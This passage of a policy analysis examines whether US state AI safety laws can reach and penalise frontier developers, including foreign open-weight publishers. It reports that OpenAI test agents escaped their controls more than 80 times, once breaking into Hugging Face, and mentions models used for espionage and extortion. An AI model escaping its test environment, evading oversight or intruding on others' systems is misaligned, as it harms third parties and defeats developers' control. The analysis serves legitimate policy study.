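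The column on models gives defenders less support. Without published compute totals, outsiders can't tell whether most of these were frontier models. If Claude Code was running a model below the threshold in 2025, its developer, though covered, would have no duty to report a repeat of either attack today. Even if the model were above the threshold, the attack might not meet the law's narrow definition of an incident. The definition of catastrophic risk may also exclude attacks like the espionage campaign, however destructive, because people made the key decisions.

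The last column separates accidents from deliberate harm. When a laboratory's own agent escapes its control, the law at least binds the company that could have prevented the accident, but it never binds the person behind a deliberate attack.

### Why the record is lopsided

A count of known incidents would exaggerate the covered companies' share even if it were otherwise complete. The extortion and the espionage became public because Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers, can see suspicious use, and chose to publish what it found. Nobody monitors downloaded models this way because, as AISI points out, developers can monitor and ban users only if they control access, and people can run copies of an open-weight model on private systems where nobody else can see how they are used.

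Suppose criminals use closed models in 100 attacks and downloaded models in another 100. If investigators trace 30% of the closed-model attacks to a model and 3% of the others, the public record will include 30 cases involving closed models and three involving downloaded ones. Closed models will appear to be used ten times as often, though criminals used both equally often. The Ukrainian case became known because investigators found the malicious software, which contained its requests to a model hosted online. If the hackers had run the model on their own machines to write the code beforehand, the finished program might have contained no sign of the model.

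Known accidents are also an unreliable guide to whether harm comes from covered or uncovered models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta probably run more tests with powerful agents than anyone else, so they should have more accidents. Their size and press attention also make an intrusion hard to keep quiet. A smaller laboratory in China or Europe could have had a similar accident without anyone connecting the intrusion to an AI model. But nobody knows how many such cases exist, and the lack of reports is not evidence that there are many.

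Some of the bias in the evidence makes covered models look less harmful than uncovered ones. Covered companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to leave out those that make their safeguards look bad. Outsiders also test open-weight models unusually thoroughly because anyone can download them, and competitors have a motive to publicize the results. GLM-5.3's capabilities are therefore well documented, but there is almost no evidence of how criminals have used it.

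According to the published accounts, none of these cases came close to the scale of harm in the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. A record of smaller harms such as break-ins and extortion may be a poor guide to where a catastrophe would come from.

### What a model adds to the danger

The use of a model in an attack does not show that the model made the attack worse. Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what was already possible with search engines, existing software, human experts and other models. It depends on what else is available, so the same model can have a high marginal risk at release and almost none a year later.

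Suppose a gang of hackers manages four break-ins a year without AI, 10 with the best open-weight model, and 20 with the leading closed model if it has no safeguards. Compared with no AI, the closed model adds 16 break-ins, but its marginal risk is 10 because the gang can already download the open-weight model. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would therefore reduce the total from 20 to 10, not four.

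This also gives a value for *d*, the fraction of averted risk that comes back elsewhere. The safeguards prevent the 16 break-ins that the closed model made possible, but the gang still commits six of them with the open-weight model, so *d* is 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.38. If the open-weight model improves until it allows 18 break-ins a year, *d* rises to about 0.88. For deliberate misuse, then, how much good the laws can do depends largely on the capability lag, and they can still do some good with a lag of four to eight months.

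Critics have their strongest case with a model like GLM-5.3. Attackers could not get the same help from Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted it, or from older open-weight models, which were weaker. Releasing GLM-5.3 therefore added real risk, but less than the Firefox experiment may suggest, since skilled attackers already knew about the weakness created by the delay between a fix and an update. The model makes that weakness cheaper to exploit and lets more people exploit it. Its openness also helps defenders find flaws in their own systems, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

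By the same reasoning, a state would gain little by covering one more open-weight developer when several publish models of similar ability, because each adds little to what the others have already made available. If a rule had stopped only Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have arrived about ten weeks later with comparable or greater ability. To reduce misuse for longer than that, a law would have to bind nearly every developer near the same level.

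Accidents during testing give defenders of the laws their clearest support, because they don't involve a user who could have switched to an uncovered model. None of the harm to Hugging Face would have happened otherwise, and all of it was within the control of a company that the laws cover. The damage was small, but the models will be more capable in future tests.

Their claim about misuse is weaker but still holds. State-sponsored hackers broke into companies long before Claude existed, so Claude mostly added speed and scale. Without access to it in September 2025, the Chinese group could have used an open-weight model. But AISI estimates that the best of those were then six to ten months behind in hacking, and they would probably have done less of the work unaided. Restricting the leading model would have hindered the attackers somewhat, though it would hinder them less in 2026 because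 the gap has narrowed.

Defenders can credit the laws only if *r* in the formula is also well above zero, which a model's high marginal risk doesn't guarantee. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview without any state requiring it to.

Almost all of this evidence is about hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. AISI cautions that its results don't carry over to other abilities. Biological weapons are the danger that lawmakers and industry have cited most often. On that danger, the tests described here show only that Chinese models answer science questions nearly as well as American ones and that GLM-5.2 refuses fewer of the sensitive questions.

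## Whether a state can reach developers outside its borders

Four conditions must hold before a state such as California or New York can enforce its AI safety law against a developer that has no office there, whether the developer is based in Texas, France or China. The statute must apply to the developer, a court must have jurisdiction over it, the Constitution must allow the state to regulate it, and the state must be able to collect a penalty.

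California can more easily reach most of the best-known American AI laboratories, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and its courts can hear any claim against a company based in the state. New York and Illinois have to regulate those laboratories as out-of-state companies, as California does with developers based elsewhere.

### The link to the state that each law requires

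Read literally, California's SB 53 covers frontier developers with no operations, staff or customers in the state. A court would probably still look for some conduct in California, such as offering the model to people there. California courts presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct elsewhere unless lawmakers clearly meant it to, a rule the state's supreme court applied in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), and SB 53 contains no clear statement of that kind.

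The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, by contrast, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the state defend the law in court.

The Illinois General Assembly used similar words, but only in the section that requires large frontier developers to register. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* treats a link to Illinois as a condition of the whole Act, but the text sets no condition on where the model is for the duties to publish a framework, hire an auditor and report incidents. The difference may matter little in practice, because Illinois courts presume that state statutes don't apply outside Illinois.

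| | Link required for most duties | Link required for registration |
|---|---|---|
| California | None stated | No registration duty |
| New York | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | The developer develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state |
| Illinois | None stated | Same as New York |

New York's general link depends on where the model is, regardless of who put it there, while the link for registration depends on what the developer itself does. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it in Buffalo, the model is operating in New York even if its developer has no customers in the state. Perault and Ramaswamy objected to the general link in 2025 because it could make a company liable for a service that somebody else built on its model, but New York kept the link's wording in the amended law.

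A company that fails to register in New York or Illinois faces daily penalties that total $365,000 over a full year, plus its share of the program's costs. Companies register by providing their owners, office addresses and people to contact. Neither law requires a foreign company to agree to be sued in the state's courts or to name an agent who can accept a lawsuit on its behalf.

### Whether a court can hear the case

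Even if a statute covers a developer, a court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that defendant. When a company is sued outside its home state, the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires that the company deliberately did business in the state or directed its conduct there, that the claim arises from or relates to that conduct, and that it is fair to make the company defend itself there.

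The Supreme Court explained the second condition in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, and argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the accident. The justices who heard the case ruled unanimously against Ford. The company advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana, and the claim was closely enough related to that business even though her car had come from elsewhere.

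The reasoning applies fairly well to a safety law. Suppose a company in Texas sells Californians access to its frontier model and never publishes a framework. Its managers decided in Texas not to write one, but the failure concerns a product the company sells in California. The connection is weaker if the company keeps its frontier model for internal use and sells Californians only a smaller model distilled from it. It could then argue that its California business is unrelated to the model the law covers.

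*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) dealt with online services. While in California, Brandon Briskin used his phone to buy exercise clothes from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He accused Shopify of installing tracking software on the phone and building a profile of him without his consent. Shopify replied that it treated Californians like everyone else. By 10 votes to 1, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company doesn't have to single out a state to be sued there. Shopify could be sued in California because it knowingly dealt with a device there, for profit, as a regular part of its business.

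That reasoning would probably apply to a company that sells model access to Californians, because the company takes their money, can usually tell where they are, and runs its model to answer them. But *Briskin* binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general would normally sue in state court, which could disagree, as could courts in New York and Illinois.

Jurisdiction is harder to establish over a developer that only publishes weights on a public site. The developer uploads the files once, for everyone, and may never learn who downloads them or where. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let New Jersey hear a claim against an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there. The manufacturer had targeted the American market through a distributor but had not targeted New Jersey. A foreign laboratory that earns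 nothing in a state and only posts files has a better argument against jurisdiction than that manufacturer did.

New York could argue that a developer outside the state has dealt with a New York company if it uploads a model to Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing weights, which has its headquarters in New York City. A court might consider that contact sufficient, or it might treat the location of the host's offices as incidental. A developer could avoid the risk of falling under New York's jurisdiction this way by posting the weights on a Chinese site.

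The major Chinese open-weight developers mostly don't fit this pattern, however. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to models that they run themselves. If they sell access to people in the state, those sales may give the state's courts power over a claim about the same model's missing safety documents. The state must still deliver the lawsuit properly. China doesn't accept delivery by mail under the relevant treaty, so the papers usually have to go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

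### Whether the Constitution allows it

The most common constitutional objection rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it unduly, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A memo from an industry group, the American Innovators Network (2025), divides the doctrine into rules against discrimination, excessive burdens and regulation beyond a state's borders.

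A claim of discrimination against out-of-state developers is unlikely to decide a case about these laws. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the major state AI laws it considers treats outsiders worse than locals. New York's exemption for academic research covers only colleges in the state, which looks like a small advantage for local institutions. But training above 10^26 FLOP costs far more than a university can normally pay, so the exemption probably has little effect on trade between states.

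The main test for laws that don't discriminate comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which said that such a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The grower had a plant just across the border in California, and obeying the order would have meant building another in Arizona for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

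The Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from very tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The justices agreed that a law isn't automatically invalid because it affects what people do elsewhere. Five also rejected the producers' claim under *Pike*, some because they saw no substantial burden on interstate trade and others because they thought judges couldn't weigh animal welfare against money. Four dissenters would have let the claim go ahead. They pointed to estimated costs of $290 million to $348 million, as Perault and Ramaswamy recount.

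Perault and Ramaswamy think that AI developers can still win because they have fewer choices than the pork producers in *Ross*. A pork producer could change all its farms, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there. But a developer can't write a safety document that covers only the risks in one state, and an open-source developer can't keep its model out of one. Many users also pay nothing, so a developer may have no price to raise.

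Frazier distinguishes *Ross* by arguing that state rules on training would change the model itself, whereas California's pork law left the product unchanged. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also argues that AI is tied to interstate trade in a way that pork is not.

One reply is that technology companies can now adapt to local law more easily than this argument assumes. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Supreme Court has recognized in recent decisions that modern platforms can tailor their services to each jurisdiction, which weakens claims that a state law imposes an undue burden or regulates beyond the state's borders. This reply is convincing for a chatbot whose operator can check a user's location, but not for a developer who has published a model's weights and can't control where they are used.

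The better reply is that the three laws mostly require documents, which a company can write once for the whole country. If five large developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, they would spend $50 million in total, about a sixth of the estimated costs in *Ross*. A judge who shares Perault and Ramaswamy's low opinion of procedural duties might still see little benefit in the laws, but fairly small costs don't make a burden clearly excessive, even when the benefits are very small.

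Their argument is strongest for a developer that does no business in the state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota drug-price law that applied to a manufacturer's out-of-state sales if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan. New York's law requires only a general link to the state, so it could work in much the same way if a developer releases weights abroad and someone else brings them to New York. Other parts of the Constitution may lead to the same result. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, a state needs a "significant contact" with out-of-state conduct to regulate it. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* notes that courts and scholars still disagree about which clause the limit comes from, so its reach is hard to predict.

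Frazier has since proposed a broader limit in *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), which would distinguish state laws that merely burden interstate trade from those that obstruct it. The proposal builds on a 1925 case in which Washington State refused to let a man run a bus line to Portland because existing services were adequate. A duty to publish a safety plan seems to be a permissible burden. The registration rules come closer to obstruction because they forbid a large developer to operate without a filing, but the filing consists of a form and a fee, and the statute gives the state no discretion to refuse it.

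A company might argue that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about risks in terms it doesn't accept. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. SB 53 lets a company choose its own risk thresholds, and much of what it must disclose is factual, but assessing catastrophic risk involves judgment. This argument may be less useful to foreign laboratories, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, though their American users do.

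Courts can also strike down a state disclosure law because it interferes with foreign policy. California once required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors with unpaid claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by 5 votes to 4 because it conflicted with the president's policy of settling those claims by agreement with European governments. State AI safety laws are less vulnerable to this challenge because they treat foreign and American developers alike. They would be more vulnerable if the United States and China reached an agreement on AI safety and a state kept demanding more from Chinese companies than the agreement did.

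As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The nearest cases are xAI's, including its late 2025 suit against California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI observes that the suit previews arguments against other transparency laws, and that OpenAI and Anthropic simply published the summaries. A trial judge refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026).

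On April 9, 2026, xAI also sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The company argued that Colorado was regulating work done wholly outside the state and pointed out that it had no offices there, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it. The agreement did not settle the constitutional question.

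The federal government could also sue over the safety laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that it considers unconstitutional or preempted by existing federal rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* names SB 53 as a possible target on free-speech grounds and calls the task force's theories fragile or untested. If a court rejected only part of SB 53, such as its application to a company with no Californian customers, the rest could survive because the Legislature made the law's provisions severable.

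### Whether a state can collect

A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who never appears. In 2020 Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and several Chinese institutions over the COVID-19 pandemic. An appeals court threw out most of the case but let Missouri pursue its claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. China didn't take part, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24.5 billion. The award was mostly for lost tax revenue and included triple damages under antitrust law.

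Missouri officials promised to seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland, but had announced no recovery by the end of 2025. That December, Missouri said the city of Wuhan and two Chinese research institutions had sued it in a Chinese court for about $50 billion.

Collecting from an AI company would be somewhat easier than the case suggests. Legal immunity protects most of the property that foreign governments hold in the United States, but a private company has no such protection unless it counts as an arm of a foreign government. A court can order the seizure of the company's American bank accounts, offices or stakes in American businesses. A state can also seek money that others owe the company. For example, if Apple or Google collects subscription fees for a Chinese chatbot, California could ask a court to redirect those payments.

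A state would struggle to enforce a fine or civil judgment against a company with no American assets or income. The United States has no treaty with China on enforcing civil judgments, and courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines. Even a Texas court might hesitate to enforce a Californian penalty. American states must generally honor one another's money judgments, but a Texas developer could argue that an old exception for penal laws applies.

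Collecting a penalty might discourage a developer's next release, but it wouldn't undo the release of an open-weight model. Stored at one byte each, the 320 billion parameters of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about 43 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Each copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off. A court can order one website to delete the files, but that wouldn't affect copies on thousands of other machines.

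### Three cases

Suppose three companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in worldwide revenue, but none has published a framework. The first is a Texas laboratory that serves Californians, the second is a Chinese company that sells subscriptions in the United States, and the third is a foreign company that releases its weights for free and has no American business. The likely outcome for each is given below.

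| | Texas laboratory | Chinese paid service | Foreign open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statute apply? | Yes | Yes | Probably in New York, doubtful in California and Illinois |
| Can a court hear the case? | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Does the Constitution allow it? | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| Can the state collect? | Yes | Partly | No |

The Texas laboratory is the least able to resist. If it earns $200 million a year from Californians, a $1 million penalty is only 0.5% of that income, and California can collect it from money that customers in the state owe the company. The company could challenge the law under the dormant Commerce Clause or the First Amendment, but writing the framework would usually cost less than the lawsuit, and leaving California would cost far more than either.

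Whether the Chinese service complies depends largely on how much it values its American customers. If it earns $3 million a year in California, a single maximum penalty would take a third of that, which is a serious threat if the company wants to stay. It might publish a framework, which would cost little and let it choose its own commitments. It might also ignore the lawsuit until the state starts to intercept its payments, then close its Californian accounts. The state would then have ended the paid service without improving the company's safety practices, and Californians could still download the weights if the company had published them.

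Even if the wording of New York's statute covers the foreign open-weight developer, the state could still fail at every later step. The developer has sought no customers in New York, which undermines both the court's power over it and the state's claim to regulate it. It also has no assets to seize. Its constitutional objection is stronger than the Texas laboratory's because it never entered New York and so can't avoid the law by withdrawing.

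A state could easily reach an American cloud company that hosts the same weights, because the company has offices, customers and bank accounts in the country. But the three laws place their safety duties on whoever trained the model, so the host has none, and the state can't reach the developer that does.

Lowering the compute threshold would therefore do little about the third case, because the law would cover more foreign developers without giving the state any more power over them. A state has more power over developers who sell to Americans, and some of them may follow its rules everywhere without a lawsuit because a single policy is simpler.

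### What states have done about Chinese services

States have responded to Chinese AI mainly by restricting its use on their own devices. On January 31, 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, Texas banned the company's app from government devices. New York and Virginia did the same in February, and Kansas later wrote a similar ban into law. In March, 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to keep DeepSeek off federal devices.

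These bans avoid nearly all the problems described above, because a state can decide what its employees install on state phones without suing anyone abroad. But they achieve much less than a safety law is meant to. Officials were mostly worried that the app would send data to China or help with surveillance. The bans don't stop private citizens from using the app or affect what DeepSeek tests before it releases a model.

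In February 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, also announced an inquiry into whether DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, had violated the state's privacy law. He demanded information from Google and Apple as well, including any documents that DeepSeek had given them before they offered its app. A state can seek information from a product's American distributors in this way when the developer is abroad and hard to question directly.

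Montana went further with a 2023 law that would have banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, throughout the state and fined TikTok and the app stores $10,000 a day for violations. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on federal power over foreign affairs. A statewide ban on a Chinese chatbot would face similar objections. Even if courts upheld the ban, ordering app stores to remove the app would not stop people from running the company's published models on their own computers.

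## Whether the laws are enforced against those they cover

Most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, so the state's power to sue them under SB 53 is not in dispute. Yet it has announced no fines in the law's first eleven months. New York and Illinois cannot fine anyone until their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The public record under SB 53 consists mainly of two accusations by a watchdog group. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but under older laws.

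### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

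OpenAI replied that it needs the safeguards only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that the company's own experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

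The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global tests of autonomous work and OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading from the start. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. To win a case, the state would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had misread its own rule or misjudged its own model.

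The state might also have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework only for frontier models. In a CSIS count from May 2026, GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI model above 10^26 FLOP. In its reply to Nolan, OpenAI did not deny that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model, but it could still do so in court.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety and transparency, and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not since announced any action on this complaint.

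Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project had broadened its accusation in September and now alleged at least three violations during the year. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers and use the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

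This accusation is stronger than the one in February because anyone can check a safety report for a missing rating. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it would still need to explain why its report left out a whole category, because SB 53 requires a large developer's report on a new frontier model to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied, and said the newer document explains how its existing practices match regulatory requirements. If a court accepted that account, the tiers might not bind OpenAI.

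### The investigation and lawsuit over Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). In an August 4 letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

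SB 53 played little part in this. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under the law, said at an August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Snow is probably right about the kinds of incident that require death or injury. He is less clearly right about incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the law counts as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt. But that clause excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke, and it requires proof that catastrophic risk materially increased.

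California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and, on September 30, served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for records (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported the same day that the office was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

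On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its experiments were strictly controlled. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got around the controls, and that the company said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

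The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as legal grounds, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

These grounds are easier to prove in some ways, because the state doesn't have to show how much computation went into the models or that anyone came close to a catastrophe. A violation of another statute can also support an unfair competition claim, so Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 in this case or a later one.

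| Route | Who can sue | Whom it covers | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's penalty clause | Attorney general only | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law, public case | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | Any business | Up to $2,500 per violation, an end to the practice, repayment |
| Unfair Competition Law, private case | Anyone who lost money or property because of the practice | Any business | An end to the practice, repayment |
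| Public nuisance, state case | Attorney general and some local officials | Anyone who creates or contributes to the nuisance | An end to the nuisance |

Because the Unfair Competition Law has no compute or revenue threshold, California could use it against a start-up or the publisher of a small open-weight model that lied to Californians about safety, even though SB 53's penalty clause excludes both. But the Unfair Competition Law does not require developers to test their models or publish a safety plan, and it usually applies after the deception or damage has occurred.

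Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They listed the Hugging Face attack alongside other intrusions and asked for a court order rather than money, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

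States can also sue AI developers without a frontier AI law. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under general state law, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence and that the company falsely assured users it was safe.

### How much a fine would hurt

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. SB 53's largest penalty for one violation is $1 million, so:

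**$1 million ÷ $13 billion ≈ 0.008% of annual revenue**

At that rate, OpenAI earns $1 million in about 40 minutes. If the state proved all three violations that the Midas Project alleged in September and won the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe about two hours of revenue. New York's top fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, is the same amount.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't explain. A missing safeguard could be one violation for the release or one for every day the model stays on the market. If each day were a separate violation, a three-month breach could cost a developer about $90 million, or 0.7% of OpenAI's revenue. A judge might well find that excessive for a single decision, and the law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation.

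A fine also has to be likely to change what a company does. The amount that a company can expect to pay is:

**expected fine = chance that the state wins a case × size of the fine**

Suppose a safeguard would delay a release and cost a company $20 million in lost sales. If the fine for skipping it is $1 million and the state has a one-in-ten chance of winning a case, the expected fine is $100,000. Even if the state were certain to win, the company would save $19 million by skipping the safeguard. Some new bills would raise the maximum fine, but that would do little if the chance of a case stays close to zero.

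The penalties in the lawsuit against OpenAI could be even smaller, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation. If the court counted each of about 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But California courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so counting that way could produce a penalty large enough to matter to it.

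A court order could matter more than either kind of fine. SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines, but under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. For example, an order to isolate every test environment would prevent the kind of accident that led to the case.

### Who checks the companies' promises

Companies write the standard that the state holds them to, so they have a reason to be vague. A company can hardly break a promise to take "appropriate measures", but it can visibly break a promise to rate every model in four categories, as OpenAI may have done. After two public disputes over specific wording, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the next company to promise less.

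Nobody routinely checks whether a company keeps even its specific promises. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Illinois will have audits from 2028. Some companies have let outside evaluators work inside the company, but SB 53 doesn't require this. Until the audits begin, officials are most likely to learn of a broken promise from the company's own documents, an employee or an accident.

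Many incidents can stay hidden from the public in the meantime. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Many were probably minor, and SB 53 may not have required a report on any of them. OpenAI gave the larger number during an investigation under the attorney general's general powers.

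Even a subpoena may not reveal everything. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI to comment on the lawsuit but reported no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If the accusation is accurate, a company can hold back a determined investigator for weeks under national attention, and could more easily put off an office making routine inquiries.

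Confidentiality keeps outsiders from filling the gap. California keeps incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' whistleblower reports out of public records. Cal OES must also leave out of its yearly public report on incidents anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are good reasons for this, since companies would report less if competitors could read the details, and a description of a successful escape might help someone repeat it. But a group like the Midas Project, which found both of the breaches it has alleged by reading public documents, can't check confidential ones.

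Most employees fall outside SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer who maintains a company's test servers may be the first to know that an agent has escaped, because they notice unexplained traffic to the open internet, but they probably aren't a "covered employee". California's general whistleblower law protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. It helps less if what they saw was dangerous but legal, as the Hugging Face incident apparently was under SB 53.

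### Who does the enforcing

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' incident reports and risk summaries, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. A developer can choose its own reasonable schedule for the summaries by telling Cal OES in writing, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Cal OES must judge whether a technical summary is complete, but the law doesn't give it power to inspect a company's records. The office has begun to hire people who can make that judgment, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice. But the state has to compete for these experts with companies that can pay far more. The report's list of contributors shows that another of its writers has gone to Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, an adviser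 on the report who has also argued for regulating companies instead of models, has gone to OpenAI.

Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers below Bonta's name. Eight lawyers is a respectable team for one case, but they face a company with billions of dollars in revenue and may need to watch several others at the same time.

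New York's arrangement is more promising. Its amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and makes large developers pay the program's costs. That should protect the office from some budget cuts. The arrangement also gives officials a continuing relationship with each registered company, whereas California's attorney general mostly gets involved after something has gone wrong. The office has not yet supervised any company, so these advantages are untested.

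### Why the law may still change behavior

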